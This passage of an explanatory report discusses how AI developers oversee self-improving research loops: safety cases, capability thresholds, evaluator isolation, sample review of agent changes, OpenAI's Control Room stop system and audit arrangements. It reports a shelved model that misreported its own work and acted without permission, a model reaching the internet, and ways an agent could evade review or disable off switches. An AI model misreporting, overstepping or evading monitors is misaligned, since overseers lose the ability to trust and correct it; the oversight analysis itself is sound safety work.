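thezvi thinks that full adoption would be a great improvement but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would count an incident from the moment a model forms the intention or makes an attempt, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. This would supply much more evidence. If safeguards stop 99 attempts in 100, a company that counts only successes will record one incident where 100 occurred, and will learn about its model's misalignment very slowly.

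OpenAI quickly put at least part of the proposal into practice. By November 18, it said it had introduced a safety case process and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every research task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification. The value of this requirement depends on how often approvers reject weak justifications.

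### Objections to relying on safety cases

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, opposes using safety cases as the main way to slow AI development. He considers a scheme in which a company must convince outside auditors before it deploys a model, and must halt development if it fails to convince them.

His first complaint is that such a brake acts too late. Blocking a dangerous deployment doesn't stop someone from stealing the company's research methods and using them elsewhere, and a company that waits until it is close to danger may not be able to stop as fast as it expected. Applying the requirement to training runs, as OpenAI proposes, makes the brake act earlier but doesn't address stolen methods.

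Westover's other complaint is harder to answer. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors will therefore have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies may end up doing what they would have done anyway, but with the auditors' approval.

Telling unconvinced auditors to refuse works only if they can withstand the pressure, which Westover doubts. A better protection is to agree in writing, before a run starts, which results would stop it. A company that has promised to stop if its monitor misses more than 3 of 300 planted violations will find it awkward to explain away seven misses. Such a promise doesn't cover dangers that nobody thought to test, so much of the objection still applies to the most capable models.

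### When AI-driven research triggers stronger rules

Companies also need to decide in advance when AI has taken over enough research to require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists AI self-improvement as one of three tracked risks, alongside biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. It requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for systems that reach its High level, and also during development for those that reach its Critical level.

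OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates a model High for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A Critical model could fully automate AI research. Signs of this would be an agent better than human research scientists, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

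Anthropic's 2025 policy set its first research threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher. A higher threshold was a dramatic acceleration, to roughly two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) reports that, in response to misalignment, the policy required an affirmative case that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

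Anthropic's speed threshold required a doubling and OpenAI's a fivefold increase, so the same loop could trigger one company's strongest rules without triggering the other's.

Whether the pace of progress has doubled depends on the baseline. Suppose progress averaged 10 points a year until 2024, rose to 15 a year, and is now 24 a year. The current pace is more than double that of the first period but only 60% faster than that of the second. METR compared Anthropic's pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, so its estimate of a doubling does not by itself show whether Anthropic has passed a threshold based on earlier years.

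A threshold that requires sustained acceleration also responds late. If a generation of models took 20 weeks in 2024, a fivefold speedup would cut this to four. A company that waited three months to confirm the speedup would have trained three more generations by then. Waiting helps the company avoid reacting to a brief fluctuation, but it delays safeguards that the first of those generations already needed. While they wait for confirmation, companies could provisionally tighten safeguards based on measures that change earlier, such as the share of research tasks that need no human intervention.

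### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

An evaluator can't provide evidence for less supervision if the system being tested can alter it, and Zhang and colleagues prove that a program with full access to itself can rewrite any rule it contains. Meituan's customer-service loop keeps the evaluator separate from the system. Jiang and colleagues take the failures used for training and the cases used for testing from different sources and never mix them. The system being tested also can't influence the final comparison on live traffic.

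Using several measures also helps. Over five rounds, the model's accuracy in simulation rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%, while user satisfaction went from 4.6 percentage points below the previous system to 1.7 points above it. A loop that measured only simulation accuracy might have detected little change.

Once a loop can revise its own method of improvement, even a good evaluator needs to be tested again. Pu and colleagues warn that such a revision can invalidate earlier verification, and that changes to auditing or rollback procedures can weaken oversight itself. They find that studies of reusable improvement methods have focused more on capability gains than on whether constraints survive and people can still intervene. A developer could plant a few faults in each new method and check that people can still find them, stop the loop and restore the old version. Requiring this test before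 reducing supervision is an inference from their warning, and the test would need repeating after every change to the method.

### Reviewing a sample

People can learn something about all of a loop's changes by reading a random sample. If 1% of the changes are faulty, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one faulty change. At half an hour per change, the sample takes 150 hours to read, compared with 5,000 hours for 10,000 changes. If reviewers notice only 70% of the faults they read, they need a sample of about 430 for the same chance of finding one.

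Sampling will usually miss a rare catastrophic change. If one of 10,000 changes is catastrophic, a random sample of 300 will include it only 3% of the time. People should therefore review every change they couldn't reverse, such as one that alters access rights or removes a monitor, and sample the rest.

The agent must not be able to predict which changes people will read, or influence which changes count as routine. Otherwise, a sample with no problems shows only how the agent behaves when it expects people to read its changes. This scheme is an inference, not an adopted policy, and it works only while reviewers stay attentive. The company can measure their attention by planting errors for them to find.

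### Stopping a run

Less supervision is acceptable only if people can take back control. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, under a rule OpenAI adopted in August 2026, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

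This puts the burden of proof in the right place, because uncertainty leads to a pause. It also means a real violation could continue for about an hour.

OpenAI's newer system, Control Room, shortens the last step. According to The Insider, every research task has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model needs permission from Control Room before it produces output. When somebody stops a task, the next request fails. The system keeps recent permissions briefly, so stopping can take up to 35 seconds, about a hundredth of the hour that the August rule allows for alerting people and letting them decide. A monitoring model can also stop a task without waiting for a human decision.

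If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, frontier research models lose permission to run until it recovers. This matters more than the 35 seconds because an agent that disabled Control Room would stop itself, whereas an agent that disables an ordinary off switch keeps running. The design still depends on every model going through Control Room, and OpenAI says it continually looks for models running outside the system.

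日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a task now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. According to California, a run in September continued for two hours after detection. The new figures come from OpenAI, and an unannounced drill observed by an outside evaluator would be better evidence than the published stopping time of 35 seconds or less.

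### Starting again

A pause achieves little if it ends because people are impatient. OpenAI restored its research tasks one at a time after the July break-in, and a significant number of Astra tasks stayed paused until their environments met the new standards. In August, OpenAI also held back its largest planned run while it tested the model's behaviour and its own safeguards on smaller runs. For the long-task model, it built new tests from the failures it had seen, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored only limited access.

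These are company decisions about particular cases. A general rule for resuming could require four things:

- Investigators have found the cause, or have explained why the fix works without knowing it.
- The repaired system passes the situation that went wrong and new variants that nobody used in the repair.
- The monitor that missed the problem now detects planted examples of it.
- Somebody whose targets don't depend on resuming has approved the decision.

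No company has adopted this whole list. The 3/*n* rule applies again to the second item, because repairing a model changes it and earlier trials without failures then count for less.

A release gate can stop a finished product, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI shelved the model in September because, compared with its predecessor, it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and because it pushed ahead on tasks without asking permission. According to thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

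That makes it an easier test of the gate than a model that customers would love but that was dangerous for some other reason. OpenAI also hopes to train future models from the same base model, so the decision stopped only one version. OpenAI will need to show that the later models don't have the same faults.

### Who checks the developer

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Management can accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The September guidelines would add approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. thezvi would also let the board and technical staff block a decision, so that this power doesn't rest with one level of management. All of these people belong to the organisation that benefits from going ahead.

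Embedded outside evaluators work within a company and see much more than the public does. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration depended on such access, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence before publication, and OpenAI can withhold material even from its outside evaluators. Under these arrangements, a company has to show evaluators only what it has agreed to show. If an evaluator finds a problem, fixing it still depends on the company choosing to act or a law requiring it to.

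Westover's hypothetical auditors could halt development. Illinois's SB 315 at least makes auditing a legal requirement, which developers can't withdraw from as they can from a voluntary pledge. The effect of any audit law depends on whether auditors can examine internal training as well as released models, and on whether a bad finding stops any work.

Other laws already cover some internal use of models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, applies to models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal deployments where a model might get around oversight. Several of the 2026 incidents happened before deployment, during training and testing.

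The White House accord of September 29, 2026 has wider participation but less force, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes this as self-policing. The accord may still be useful because it gives the public something specific to ask a company about, such as who its auditor is.

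Common standards would make the answers easier to compare. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that risks now emerge earlier, during development. AISI offers its expertise to help companies develop best practice but does not seek to mandate requirements. Both efforts are proposals for now, and neither obliges a developer to stop a self-improvement loop.

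### Cost, competition and claims that outsiders can't check

Developers have reason to complain about the money, time and computing power that supervision takes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, and says that better security has caused significant costs and delays. With a fixed supply of chips, a 20% overhead would cut monitored work by about 17%. A two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year.

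These losses are substantial but small next to a twofold acceleration. A company moving twice as fast could lose 17% of its work and still move at about 1.66 times its old pace. Human review compares less favourably, because it takes up a larger share of the total time as everything else gets faster. This is a good reason to spend people's time on irreversible decisions.

Competition is a more serious obstacle. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that early company policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic weakened such a commitment when it rewrote its policy in 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A careful company may reasonably fear that stopping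 alone would give the lead to a careless one. But if every company reasons this way, none will pause in a close race, when they are most tempted to cut review.

Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", and that the decision must also depend on informed democratic choices. The company wants international standards that define good evidence and set a minimum for safeguards.

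An agreement between companies to slow down may conflict with antitrust law. thezvi argues that a law or lawsuit requiring them all to slow down would avoid this problem. He also suggests that Anthropic could hold back its next model while OpenAI holds back its own, which would not require an agreement.

The lack of verification does the most harm among rivals, who will comply only if they believe that others are complying. A company can publish a 35-second stopping time, a list of approvals and a count of clean tests without giving outsiders any way to check them. It also has legitimate reasons to keep the full record secret, since publishing it could help competitors copy its methods or attackers find its weaknesses.

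However, much of the useful evidence is not secret in this way. A company could let an outside evaluator choose the planted violations, run the halt drill and draw the random sample of changes, and publish the numbers of trials, scenarios and failures. The evaluator could check these numbers against transcripts that the company can't overwrite. None of this would reveal how to build the model, so a company that refused would be asking for trust while withholding evidence it could safely provide.
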